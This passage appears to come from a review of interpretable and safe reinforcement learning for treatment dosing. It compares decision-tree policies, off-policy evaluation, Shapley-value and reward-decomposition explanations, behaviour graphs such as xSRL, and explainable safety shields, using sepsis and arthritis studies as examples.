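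### Doing what most doctors did

Matsson and colleagues start from behaviour cloning, but they train a decision tree instead of a network. The tree sorts patients into *leaves*, which are groups that meet the same few conditions, and estimates how often doctors chose each treatment in each leaf. The policy keeps only the k most common treatments:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\hat\mu(a\mid s)/Z_k & \text{if } a \text{ is among the } k \text{ most common}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

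Here μ̂(a|s) is the estimated share of doctors who chose treatment a in that leaf. Z_k is the total share of the treatments kept, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose doctors chose treatment A for 50% of the patients in one leaf, B for 30%, C for 15% and D for 5%. With k = 1, the policy always gives A. With k = 2, it gives A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and B with probability 37.5%. In practice, the doctor would choose between A and B, using the percentages as a guide.

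A second version also uses the recorded outcomes. Among the k most common treatments, it picks the one with the highest average outcome in the leaf:

$$\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\text{Top-}k(s)} O(s,a)$$

This version gives B if patients who received B did better than those who received A. It never gives D unless k is 4, however well the few patients who received D did. It would therefore not choose a high dose just because two patients received it and survived.

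With k = 1, both kinds of explanation are short and involve no critic or multiplier. The policy gives this dose because most doctors gave it to patients who met these conditions. If a condition uses 65 rather than 60, that is because 65 better separated patients whom doctors treated differently.

The study tested the method on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease, and on sepsis. For arthritis, it used registry data on 1,565 patients starting their first biologic or similarly targeted drug. There were eight treatment options, and the reward was 10 minus the patient's disease activity score at the next visit, where a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. For sepsis, it used the first 24 hours of 11,482 patients' records, with the AI Clinician's 25 dose pairs and its reward of ±100. The study repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of each dataset, building the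 policies on one part and evaluating them on the other. It was offline and its policies are interpretable, but it set no cost limit.

Arthritis patients usually stay on the same drug, so a single decision tree tends to split first on the previous treatment and then repeat the same rules in each branch. Matsson and colleagues avoid this by using one tree to predict whether the doctor changes the treatment, another to predict the new treatment, and a third for the first visit. Each tree has at most nine levels and at least 1% of its training cases in every leaf, so no tree can have more than 100 leaves.

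The trees scored 94.9 at predicting the arthritis doctors' choices, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A recurrent neural network that used the full patient history scored 91.8. For sepsis, the trees scored 86.8 and the network 88.1. The readable trees predicted about as well as the network, as Rudin would expect, but the task was to predict what doctors do, which is easier than improving on it.

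### How many patients support an estimate

Nobody had treated patients with these policies, so the authors had to estimate from the records how well they would do. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would probably have chosen too:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

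where w_i is the weight of patient i, R_i is that patient's total reward, and V̂ is the estimated value of the policy.

If a policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and doctors chose that dose 60% of the time, then only 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7% of patients received the policy's dose at all six decisions. Each of those patients gets a weight of about 21, and the rest get zero. If doctors chose the policy's dose only 20% of the time, one patient in 15,625 would match, and the sepsis dataset has fewer patients than that.

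The *effective sample size* shows when a few of the n patients dominate an estimate:

$$n_e=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}$$

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the effective sample size is 10,000/8,290 ≈ 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient.

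The table shows Matsson and colleagues' average estimates. The four policies with "Q-learning" in their names come from reinforcement learning, and the batch-constrained and conservative versions were designed for offline use.

| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded practice | −1.1 | 779.0 | 71.6 | 2,297.0 |
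| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 0.7 | 406.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Three most common (k = 3) | −0.5 | 639.2 | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

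The policy that picks doses at random has the highest estimate for sepsis, 97.9, but its effective sample size is only 1.6. Taken at face value, the estimate means that 99% of patients would survive, against 86% under their doctors. Most patients in the records survived, so an estimate that depends on one or two of them will usually depend on survivors and come out close to 100. Deep Q-learning's estimate of 89.3 has an effective sample size of 1.7 and is about as reliable. On arthritis, the random policy scored higher than all four reinforcement learning policies.

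The k = 1 policy has far more support in the data than the reinforcement learning policies. For arthritis, its effective sample size is 406.1, compared with 3.0 to 7.3 for the reinforcement learning policies. For sepsis, it is 64.1, compared with 1.7 to 19.3. Its estimated value for arthritis is 0.7, which corresponds to an average disease score of 9.3, compared with 11.1 under the doctors. Over the 50 splits, the middle half of its value estimates ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the doctors' range of −1.2 to −1.0.

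The sepsis result is much weaker. The effective sample size of 64.1 is less than 3% of the number of test patients, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' 71.6. For the k = 3 policy, the range was 73.7 to 76.6, entirely above the doctors' value. But all these ranges come from repeatedly splitting the same patients, so they probably understate the uncertainty about new patients.

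A large effective sample size also doesn't protect against bias. The k = 1 estimate uses only patients whose doctors made the usual choice every time. If doctors depart from the usual choice when a patient looks worse in a way the records don't capture, the remaining patients are healthier than average and the policy looks better than it is. Matsson and colleagues assume that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, and warn that the estimates for the outcome-guided policy may be too high if this is false.

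The k = 1 policy is easy to evaluate because it stays close to what doctors did, but a neural network that copied the doctors' most common choices would probably be about as easy. The tree's advantage is that a doctor can inspect its groups of patients. If patients in one leaf received very different treatments, the doctor may know of a reason that isn't in the records.

### Other ways to learn a readable tree

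Matsson and colleagues' trees use a patient's history only through variables the designers have defined. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a tree that learns what to carry forward from one visit to the next. Each leaf produces an action and a set of numbers that summarize the history, and these numbers become inputs at the next visit. The rules a doctor sees can therefore change from visit to visit. Training starts with a single split and adds more only where they improve predictions for patients held out of the training data.

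POETREE learns offline by imitating doctors, without a reward or cost signal. In one test it predicted which of 1,625 patients in an Alzheimer's study would be sent for a brain scan. It learned that doctors keep scanning while a diagnosis is uncertain and stop once they have confirmed dementia, which matches published guidelines. On antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients, it scored 68 on a scale where 50 is equivalent to guessing. A recurrent network scored 67, and an ordinary decision tree that doesn't use history scored 50.

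Pace and colleagues also asked five UK clinicians to rate out of ten how well they could understand each model. The ordinary tree got 9.3, POETREE 8.3 and the recurrent network 0.3, even though the network came with an analysis of which variables mattered. The sample is tiny, and the ratings measure how well the clinicians felt they understood the models.

POETREE's readable tree is also a simplified version of the tree it trains. During training, each split weighs all the variables together and gives a probability of going left or right. To make a split readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the variable with the largest weight. This kind of conversion can make the tree perform worse. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained similar "soft" trees to balance a pole, and the score fell from 500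 to 128 after conversion.

Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, needs no conversion because its tree makes ordinary yes-or-no splits whenever it acts. Training uses a smooth approximation only to work out which way to adjust the splits. SYMPOL learns online in simulated tasks, with no cost limit. Its trees had 50.5 nodes on average, including leaves. They matched a neural network at balancing a pole but did much worse at landing a simulated spacecraft, scoring −57 against the network's 241.

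One of their experiments is probably the best demonstration of why a readable policy is useful. An agent learned to consistently cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. But the tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, and none of its rules mentioned the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by inspecting them. The researchers then retrained SYMPOL with random positions, and the new tree included rules for finding the goal.

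Reading the tree shows what the agent will do, but it does not explain every threshold, because SYMPOL trains its tree with a neural critic.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best tree of a fixed size. It first calculates how good each state is under the current tree. It then looks for the tree that improves most on those values, ruling out groups of trees once it proves that none of them is the best. It repeats these two steps. In one task, a tiger chases an antelope around a five-by-five grid, and the resulting tree covers all 625 states with eight rules.

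Finding a good small tree is still hard with SPOT. On the firewire benchmark, it scored −0.01 after an hour when it started from a random policy, and 0.64 when it started from a tree found by an earlier exact method, introduced in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). SPOT also requires the probability of every transition between states. A hospital could estimate these from its records, but SPOT would then optimize the tree for those estimates, including their errors. It doesn't use pessimism to avoid rarely recorded doses.

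### Copying a network into a tree

The most common approach is to train a neural network first and then *distil* it, which means training a tree to imitate it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed, does this in a loop:

1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
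3. Run the tree, and label each state it reaches with the action that the network would take there.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, fit another tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

VIPER also weights each state by the network's predicted reward from that state minus its predicted reward for the worst action there. The tree therefore learns most from states where a mistake could greatly reduce the reward.

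The third step is the problem for offline learning. A tree that imitates imperfectly will sometimes reach states that the network would have avoided, and it needs examples of what to do there. In a simulator, VIPER runs the tree to collect them. A hospital can't let an unfinished tree treat patients, and its records contain only the states that followed from the doctors' doses. If the hospital fits the tree to those states alone, mistakes can compound as they do in plain imitation. It could simulate the missing states with a model learned from the records, but the model would be least reliable there.

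VIPER's weights would also be less reliable offline. The action with the lowest predicted reward may be one that doctors almost never took, and a pessimistic critic is designed to lower the predictions for such actions further. Many of the tree's branches could then be used for states that look critical only because of a gap in the records.

Even with a simulator, distilling a network into a small tree can work badly. Xiong and colleagues point out that the tree may use up its few branches copying parts of the network's behaviour that hardly affect the reward. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that a distilled tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. In Marton and colleagues' tests on swinging up a pendulum, the network scored −191, a five-level tree distilled from it scored −1,251, and SYMPOL scored −323.

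### Are small trees good enough?

Trees that perform well are often too large to read. The bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Polenciuc, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence because it trained trees on fixed data from simulated robots, though without a safety constraint. The smallest trees, with about eight leaves, scored 8.0 on average, and those with about 32 leaves scored 10.7. Trees of unlimited size scored 63.6, and a combination of 1,000 trees scored 76.8.

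Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, suggest shrinking a large tree by removing branches that the policy rarely uses, keeping each cut only if the reward stays high enough. On a spacecraft-landing task, they reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4, although results varied widely between runs. But they test every cut by running the policy again, which isn't possible with patients. They also measure readability by counting leaves and have not yet tested it with readers.

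A better reply is that dosing differs from controlling a robot. A robot needs finely graded forces at its joints, and each leaf of Polenciuc's trees gives one fixed set of forces, so a tree with eight leaves can produce only eight. A sepsis policy chooses among 25 dose pairs every four hours, and doctors already follow written guidelines, some in the form of trees, for many such decisions. The low scores of Polenciuc's trees may therefore be weak evidence about how small trees would perform in medicine. But nobody has shown that a small tree can match the best possible sepsis policy, and given the effective sample sizes above, current records probably could not settle the question.

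Trees also struggle with images, text and time series, although they do very well on tables, as Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. An ordinary split tests one variable at a time, and a single pixel of an X-ray means almost nothing. VIPER learned to play the video game Pong only because its designers gave it a symbolic description of the game instead of the screen image.

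Intensive care records are mostly tables, which makes it easier to build a policy people can read. Matsson and colleagues described each sepsis patient with about 20 variables, and their decision trees predicted doctors' choices almost as well as a neural network with the full history. But the designers have to choose those variables and decide how to summarize hours of measurements. If averaging blood pressure over four hours removes a warning sign, reading the tree won't reveal it.

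The most serious gap for safe reinforcement learning is that none of these methods enforces a cost limit. Matsson and colleagues' policy is cautious in that it avoids doses that few doctors gave to similar patients. But if most doctors give too much fluid, the k = 1 policy turns their habit into a rule for everyone. A regulator also can't tell from the policy how much harm to expect.

Some limits would be easy to add. If the rule is never to give more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours, designers can delete any treatment that breaks it, and anyone can check the result by reading the dose in each leaf. An opaque network offers no such simple check. (A small tree could also describe only a shield and leave the policy opaque.)

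A limit on the patient's condition, such as blood lactate, is harder to enforce because it depends on how patients respond to the dose. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of Pong, after they lengthened the paddle slightly to fix a case where it lost. They could prove this because they knew exactly how the ball moves. For a sepsis patient, designers could use the average lactate recorded after each treatment in a leaf. But that average also reflects what the doctors did next, which the new policy might not do.

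## The view that a complex policy can be explained after training

If a hospital finds that small decision trees perform too poorly, or can't reliably limit something like blood lactate, it could keep its best neural network and build a separate explanation of it. The network wouldn't have to be simple, and the hospital could give one explanation to the doctor at the bedside and another to the regulator. It could also improve either explanation later without changing anyone's treatment. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) argue in *xSRL* that because safe reinforcement learning reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, the people in charge need some way to tell whether an agent is behaving correctly or malfunctioning.

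Rudin objects that any such account must be wrong about some cases. This clearly applies to a readable model that imitates the whole network, such as VIPER's trees. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach to continuous actions, such as a steering force. Each of its rules tests a weighted sum of the state variables and then calculates the action with a short formula. Like VIPER, ORCAID has to run the policy in its environment to collect examples, which a hospital can't do.

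The objection is weaker against explanations that answer a narrower question, such as which measurement raised the dose. These explanations aren't meant to replace the network, so they can be incomplete without being false.

### Which inputs mattered

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected an agent's decision. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus and colleagues, 2017) presents such maps for agents that play video games. The method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes. It repeats this across the screen, then colours the patches that made the most difference. One map covers the actor, which chooses the action, and another covers the critic, which predicts the score. A viewer can therefore see whether an object affected the agent's choice or only its prediction.

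Saulières counts 32 works that use saliency maps on reinforcement learning agents, more than any other way of showing which inputs mattered. But the maps suit only agents whose state is an image, and researchers have questioned their reliability.

One way to explain a trained policy's dose for a sepsis patient is to change one of the numbers that describe the patient's state and see whether the dose changes. But the variables are related, so raising blood pressure alone may produce a combination of values that no real patient could have.

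*Shapley values* deal with this by averaging over realistic cases. In game theory, where they originated, they divide the credit for a joint result among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and the third party has two. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

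To calculate a player's value, add the players one at a time in every possible order, and average how much the result changes when that player joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr)$$

Here F is the set of all players, C is a group that doesn't include player i, and v(C) is the result C achieves. The fraction is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the players in C come before i.

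In reinforcement learning, the state variables are the players. Suppose a policy gives a high vasopressor dose to 20% of all patients, 60% of those with Anna's blood pressure, 40% of those with her lactate level, and 90% of those with both. Blood pressure adds 40 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 45. Lactate adds 20 or 30 points, so its value is 25. Together they account for the whole 70-point difference between Anna and the average patient.

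Beechey and colleagues set four conditions for a fair division of credit. One is that the credits always add up in this way, and another is that a variable that never changes the result gets no credit. Shapley values are the only division that meets all four.

Beechey and colleagues also separate three things that such credits might explain: the agent's behaviour, the actual outcome, and a prediction of the outcome. For example, old age might greatly lower a critic's prediction of survival without changing the dose. A chart that gives age a large influence would then describe the prediction accurately but mislead readers about the dose. They found that earlier work often didn't make clear which of the three it explained, and that none of it explained outcomes. Their own outcome credits measure how much reward the agent would lose by acting in one particular state without knowing a variable.

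Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of variables grows. The AI Clinician's 48 variables have about 280 trillion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train one network to predict the policy's action when some variables are hidden, and a second to estimate the credits from the first network's predictions. They tested this on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a small version with 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which for a probability still allows a typical error of almost 10 percentage points.

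In a version with 36 variables, training also stabilized, but nobody could compute the exact values to check the results. The second network's low training error shows only that it agrees with the first network. One example did look sensible, since the agent's first guess, which later guesses had made redundant, received almost no credit.

Even exact credits cover only one state at a time. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, object that users can't reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour from them. Their method calculates Shapley values for states from 100 runs, groups the states by their pattern of credit, and fits an equation to the border between groups. For one agent that balances a pole on a cart, the equation is

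$$f=-0.5x-0.687\dot x-1.09\theta-\dot\theta-0.018$$

where x and ẋ are the cart's position and speed, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular speed. The sign of f determines whether to push left or right. These equations performed about as well as the original networks, so there would be little reason to keep the networks. But pole balancing is easy enough that SYMPOL's small trees also matched a network at it.

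### Why this action and not another

Knowing that low blood pressure led to a high dose doesn't tell a doctor what the dose is supposed to achieve. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by splitting the reward into meaningful types. For a simulated spacecraft, these include fuel use, crashing and landing safely. The agent learns a separate prediction for each type, and the predictions add up to the overall value of an action. To explain why the agent prefers action A to action B, the method subtracts B's predictions from A's, type by type.

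The same subtraction would work for a policy with a cost limit. The table shows it for the earlier choice between actions A and B, with a Lagrange multiplier of 1.5 and a 2-point penalty on B because B is poorly recorded.

| Reason | A minus B |
|---|---|
| Predicted benefit | +2 |
| Predicted harm, multiplied by 1.5 | −3 |
| B is poorly recorded | +2 |
| Total | +1 |

A doctor can see from this table that A would have lost if B had been better recorded. If the system chooses actions by comparing these scores, the table is part of the calculation, so Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply. If the developers have extracted a simpler policy that no longer uses the critics, the table gives only a likely reason for the choice.

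With many types of reward, the full list of advantages and disadvantages can be too long. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by finding the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose one dose is better than another for survival (+4), kidney function (+3) and length of stay (+1), but worse for fluid overload (−5) and sudden changes in dose (−1). The disadvantages add up to 6, so survival and kidney function are enough. The method then adds the fewest disadvantages that show why both are necessary. Here it adds only fluid overload, which outweighs either advantage on its own, so the doctor reads three reasons instead of five.

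The separate predictions must describe the policy actually in use. One earlier method trained each prediction as if the agent would later pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. One prediction included reward for collecting gold later, and another included reward for taking the treasure, but the agent did neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by choosing the next action from the sum of all the predictions and then updating every prediction on that same action. They prove that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores its predictions in a table.

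Feasibility-based methods such as FISOR have a milder version of the problem. Their hazard critic predicts the hazard that would remain if all later actions were as safe as possible, but the policy also seeks reward. A low predicted hazard therefore means that harm can be avoided, but not necessarily that this policy will avoid it.

A predicted cost must also be compared with a baseline, because every dose may look dangerous for a very sick patient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the *cost advantage* of an action as its predicted cost minus the cost expected in that state under the policy. If the policy's expected cost is 5, a dose with a predicted cost of 3 has a cost advantage of −2. The dose is risky, but less so than the policy's average choice in that state.

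Another way to answer "why not B?" is to find the smallest change in the patient's condition that would have led to B. If the policy would have given a lower dose at a blood pressure of 70 instead of 60, the doctor knows to check the blood pressure reading. Saulières found only five works of this kind, and the changes in them aren't always believable. One method, used to show when an agent playing Ms Pac-Man would have moved left instead of right, produced a screen without Ms Pac-Man. Another is limited to states that the agent could reach from its current one.

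### Graphs of behaviour, and xSRL

All these methods explain one decision at a time. CAPS, an earlier method from Shefin and colleagues' group, summarizes an agent's behaviour as a whole in a graph:

1. Record up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, and ask users for short descriptions that might apply to a state, such as "close to a wall".
2. Group similar states, choosing groups that predict the agent's next state well without being too numerous to read.
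3. Draw each group as a node and label it with the descriptions that fit.
4. Draw the agent's actions as arrows between nodes, with the probability of each transition.

In a graph of a sepsis treatment policy, an arrow labelled "more vasopressor" might lead from "low blood pressure, high lactate" to "normal blood pressure" 70% of the time. The graph shows what the policy does, but not whether it chooses an action to benefit the patient or to avoid harm.

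xSRL adds this information. It takes a fixed policy and trains two new critics, one for future reward and one for future safety costs. Neither needs access to the inside of the policy. xSRL then averages their predictions over the states in each group and attaches the averages to the graph. Some agents have a separate safety policy that can overrule the main one. For these, xSRL also labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group.

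Averaging the predicted risk over a group of states can hide a dangerous state. If nine states in a group have a predicted risk of 0 and the tenth has 0.8, the node for that group shows 0.08.

Shefin and colleagues explained the decisions of safe agents after training, but these agents learned online rather than from recorded data. The agents trained in simulated tasks where they had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers also tested them under attacks intended to make them fail, to see whether the graphs could expose weaknesses.

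The table shows how well the graphs matched the agents over about 2,000 steps. AdvExRL and RRL-MF each add a separate safety policy, while SQRL trains one policy for both reward and safety.

| Agent | Error in reward | Error in risk | Actions the graph predicted correctly | Correct on which policy acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 30.4% | 44.5% | 63.4% | – |
| No safety method, under attack | 39.2% | 43.1% | 42.8% | – |
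| SQRL | 25.6% | 62.8% | 32.4% | – |
| RRL-MF | 27.4% | 48.4% | 31.7% | 94.7% |
| AdvExRL | 32.6% | 33.2% | 34.25% | 59.2% |

For the three agents with a safety method, the graph got about two in three actions wrong. Shefin and colleagues describe the error in risk as below 33.5%, but that is true of only one agent in the table. RRL-MF's score of 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because the main policy made most of its decisions, so always guessing "task decision" would also have scored well. The errors in risk and reward compare the graph with critics' predictions rather than with how often the agent crashed, so a graph could match those predictions perfectly and still be misleading if they were wrong.

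The study also tested the explanations on people, which only 55 of the 238 works in Saulières's survey did. The 270 participants were students and people recruited online. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation for one of three agents, with 30 people in each of the nine conditions. The *local* explanation gave the two critics' predictions for particular high-risk states, the *global* one was a CAPS graph, and the *combined* one was the xSRL graph. After watching videos of the agent, participants answered three questions: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

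"Unsafe" below means an agent under attack with no safety method, and "safe" means an agent under attack with one. The last three columns break down the results for safe agents.

| Explanation | Unsafe agents | Safe agents | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% | 68.88% | 74.44% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Global | 60.37% | 73.7% | 80% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| Combined | 60.37% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

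Shefin and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that combining the two kinds of explanation works best. The combined explanation did no better than the plain graph on unsafe agents, where understanding matters most, and led by 3.7 percentage points on safe agents. Ninety people answered three questions about each kind of explanation, so that lead is about ten answers out of 270 and could easily be due to chance. The benefit of having a graph looks better supported. On unsafe agents, people gave about 33 more correct answers with the plain graph than with only the critics' predictions.

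Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety method and one without. On average, 70% were right with the local explanation, 84% with the global one and 81% with the combined one. For AdvExRL, which resisted attacks best, only 40% were right with the local explanation, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants did better on safe agents than on unsafe ones, even though the graphs correctly predicted fewer of the safe agents' actions. People can apparently answer such questions fairly well with a graph that mispredicts most individual actions. That may be acceptable for someone who wants a general picture of the agent, but a doctor deciding on one dose needs the prediction for that dose to be right.

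Shefin and colleagues also claim that agents with a separate safety policy are easier to understand than agents trained for safety and task performance at once. If so, designers could make safe systems easier to explain without simplifying them. The results are mixed. AdvExRL, which has a separate safety policy, beat the jointly trained SQRL with every kind of explanation. RRL-MF, which also has one, beat SQRL with local and combined explanations but scored only 40.2% with global ones, against SQRL's 73.3%.

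The 40.2% may be a misprint, because the three global scores should average 73.7%, the figure for all safe agents, but they average 64.5%. A score of 67.8% would give the right average. Even then, RRL-MF would score below SQRL with global explanations.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to SQRL. The combined explanation gave people less information about it, because the "task" and "safety" labels exist only for agents with two policies. And with only three agents, any other difference between them could account for the scores. It is still plausible that having a separate safety policy makes an agent easier to explain. When that policy overrides the main one, "the safety policy took over" is a short and true explanation, which isn't available for a single network trained for both aims.

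### Explaining a policy from records alone

xSRL collects its data by letting the agent run. A hospital would have to make do with its records, which affects some explanations much more than others.

Developers can still compute the network's dose for any set of inputs without giving it to a patient. They can search for the smallest change in a patient's inputs that would alter the dose, and they can compare the action a graph predicts with the action the network selects for every recorded patient. These methods describe what the network does, and they need no new data about how patients respond.

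Shapley values are harder because they depend on which patients count as typical. Anna has a 90% chance of getting the high dose. If the policy gives that dose to 20% of the patients it would normally see, Shapley values divide the difference of 70 percentage points among her features. If the recorded patients are sicker and the policy would give half of them the high dose, there are only 40 points to divide, although Anna and the network are the same.

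Beechey and Şimşek tested a mild version of this problem by training the network that predicts actions from partial information on the agent's own training history instead of on new runs. The error was higher. Giving more weight to recorded actions that the final policy was more likely to take reduced it, but it remained above the error with new runs. A hospital would probably do worse because it would have to estimate how likely its doctors had been to take each recorded action. The researchers knew these probabilities because the Mastermind agent had produced its own history.

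A behaviour graph needs to show what happens after the policy's doses, but the records mostly show what happened after the doctors' doses. Suppose 500 patients fall into one group and doctors gave the policy's dose 20% of the time. The developers can then estimate the first arrow from 100 patients. If doctors agreed with the policy equally often at later steps, only four patients received its doses three times in a row. The developers could instead estimate each arrow separately and join the arrows into a path, but this assumes that a patient's group captures everything important about earlier treatment.

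The critics that explain future reward and risk have the most serious problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the people who made the records never reached some state, the data contain no information about what to do there. A critic trained on those data to explain the policy has the same gap. It could learn from the recorded doses that doctors gave next, but it would then predict the results of following the policy for one dose and returning to ordinary care.

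In the earlier example, only two patients received a high dose, and both did well. A cost critic trained on these records may predict no harm from the high dose, and the policy may therefore choose it. If the developers then train a second critic to explain the choice, it will probably also predict no harm. The explanation will seem to confirm the decision even though both depend on the same two patients.

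Making the second critic pessimistic would bring back CPQ's problem of not distinguishing dangerous doses from rare ones. It would be more useful to show the predicted harm alongside the number of similar patients who received the dose, which is two in this case.

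## The view that only the safety rules need explaining

A doctor who wants to give more vasopressor than a system permits will mainly want to know why that dose is forbidden, and developers can explain this without explaining the whole policy. If a separate component restricts the policy's actions, they can make that component readable and leave the policy as complex as they like.

Such a component is usually a *shield*, which blocks actions it rates as too risky and leaves the policy to choose among the rest. A regulator could examine the shield without examining the network, and developers could later retrain the network without changing the approved rules. An explanation of the shield can also be exact, because the shield either blocks an action or allows it, and a decision tree can reproduce that result for every state. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore doesn't apply.

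Explaining only the safety rules leaves the choice among the permitted actions unexplained. If a shield for sepsis treatment blocked five of the 25 dose pairs, a doctor could learn why those five were blocked, but not why the policy picked one of the other 20.

### How a shield decides

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use decision trees to explain a shield. Their method starts from a model of the environment, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of every transition, and from a safety rule such as "never collide". It then calculates two kinds of risk:

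$$\text{risk}(s,h)=\min_{\pi}\,P(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from } s)$$

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The risk of a state is the probability of breaking the rule within h steps under the safest possible policy. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a high dose has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.01 and a 10% chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.5. The risk of the dose is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

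An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold, ε, which the user sets. Each state then falls into one of four classes:

| Class | Definition | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most ε | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions have a risk of at most ε and others don't | Only the actions with a risk of at most ε |
| Dangerous | Every action has a risk above ε, but no violation has happened yet | Only the action with the lowest risk |
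| Unsafe | A violation has already happened | Nothing |

A threshold of zero gives the strongest guarantee, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unconditional guarantees as often too conservative. Any higher threshold can let risk build up over repeated decisions without the explanations showing it. The shield applies the threshold to each decision separately and calculates risk as if all later actions will be as safe as possible. Suppose the threshold ε is 0.075 and the policy always picks a dose that has a 7.5% chance of immediate harm and otherwise returns the patient to a state with no risk. The shield permits that dose every time. Over 18 decisions, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.925¹⁸, or about 75%.

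*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving the shield a risk budget for the whole run. With a budget of 7.5%, one such dose would use it all, and the shield would then permit only doses with no risk. This keeps the total risk within the limit but makes the explanation longer, since the shield may forbid a dose today because of a risk the policy took yesterday, as with the cost allowance in the Constrained Decision Transformer.

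### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The shield prevents the car from keeping its speed, and a human operator asks why.

1. The first tree sorts all states into the four classes. The car is 4 metres from the obstacle. Any distance from 3 to 10 metres makes the state critical, so some actions are safe and others are not.
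2. The second tree covers only the states in that group and gives the permitted actions. Below 5 metres, the car may only brake. At a greater distance, it could also keep its speed.
3. The third tree shows what would follow from the forbidden action. If the car kept its speed, it would be at position 5 after one step. Even if it braked from there, it would hit the obstacle within the next two steps.

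The first two trees describe the shield's limits and match the shield exactly, but only the third gives a reason for a limit. An operator who disagreed with the 5-metre rule could look at the predicted crash and question whether the car really moves two positions per step or needs that long to stop.

When outcomes involve chance, the third tree contains several possible futures. The method starts with the forbidden action and assumes the safest action at every later step. It then adds the most likely paths to a violation, one at a time, until their total probability exceeds the threshold.

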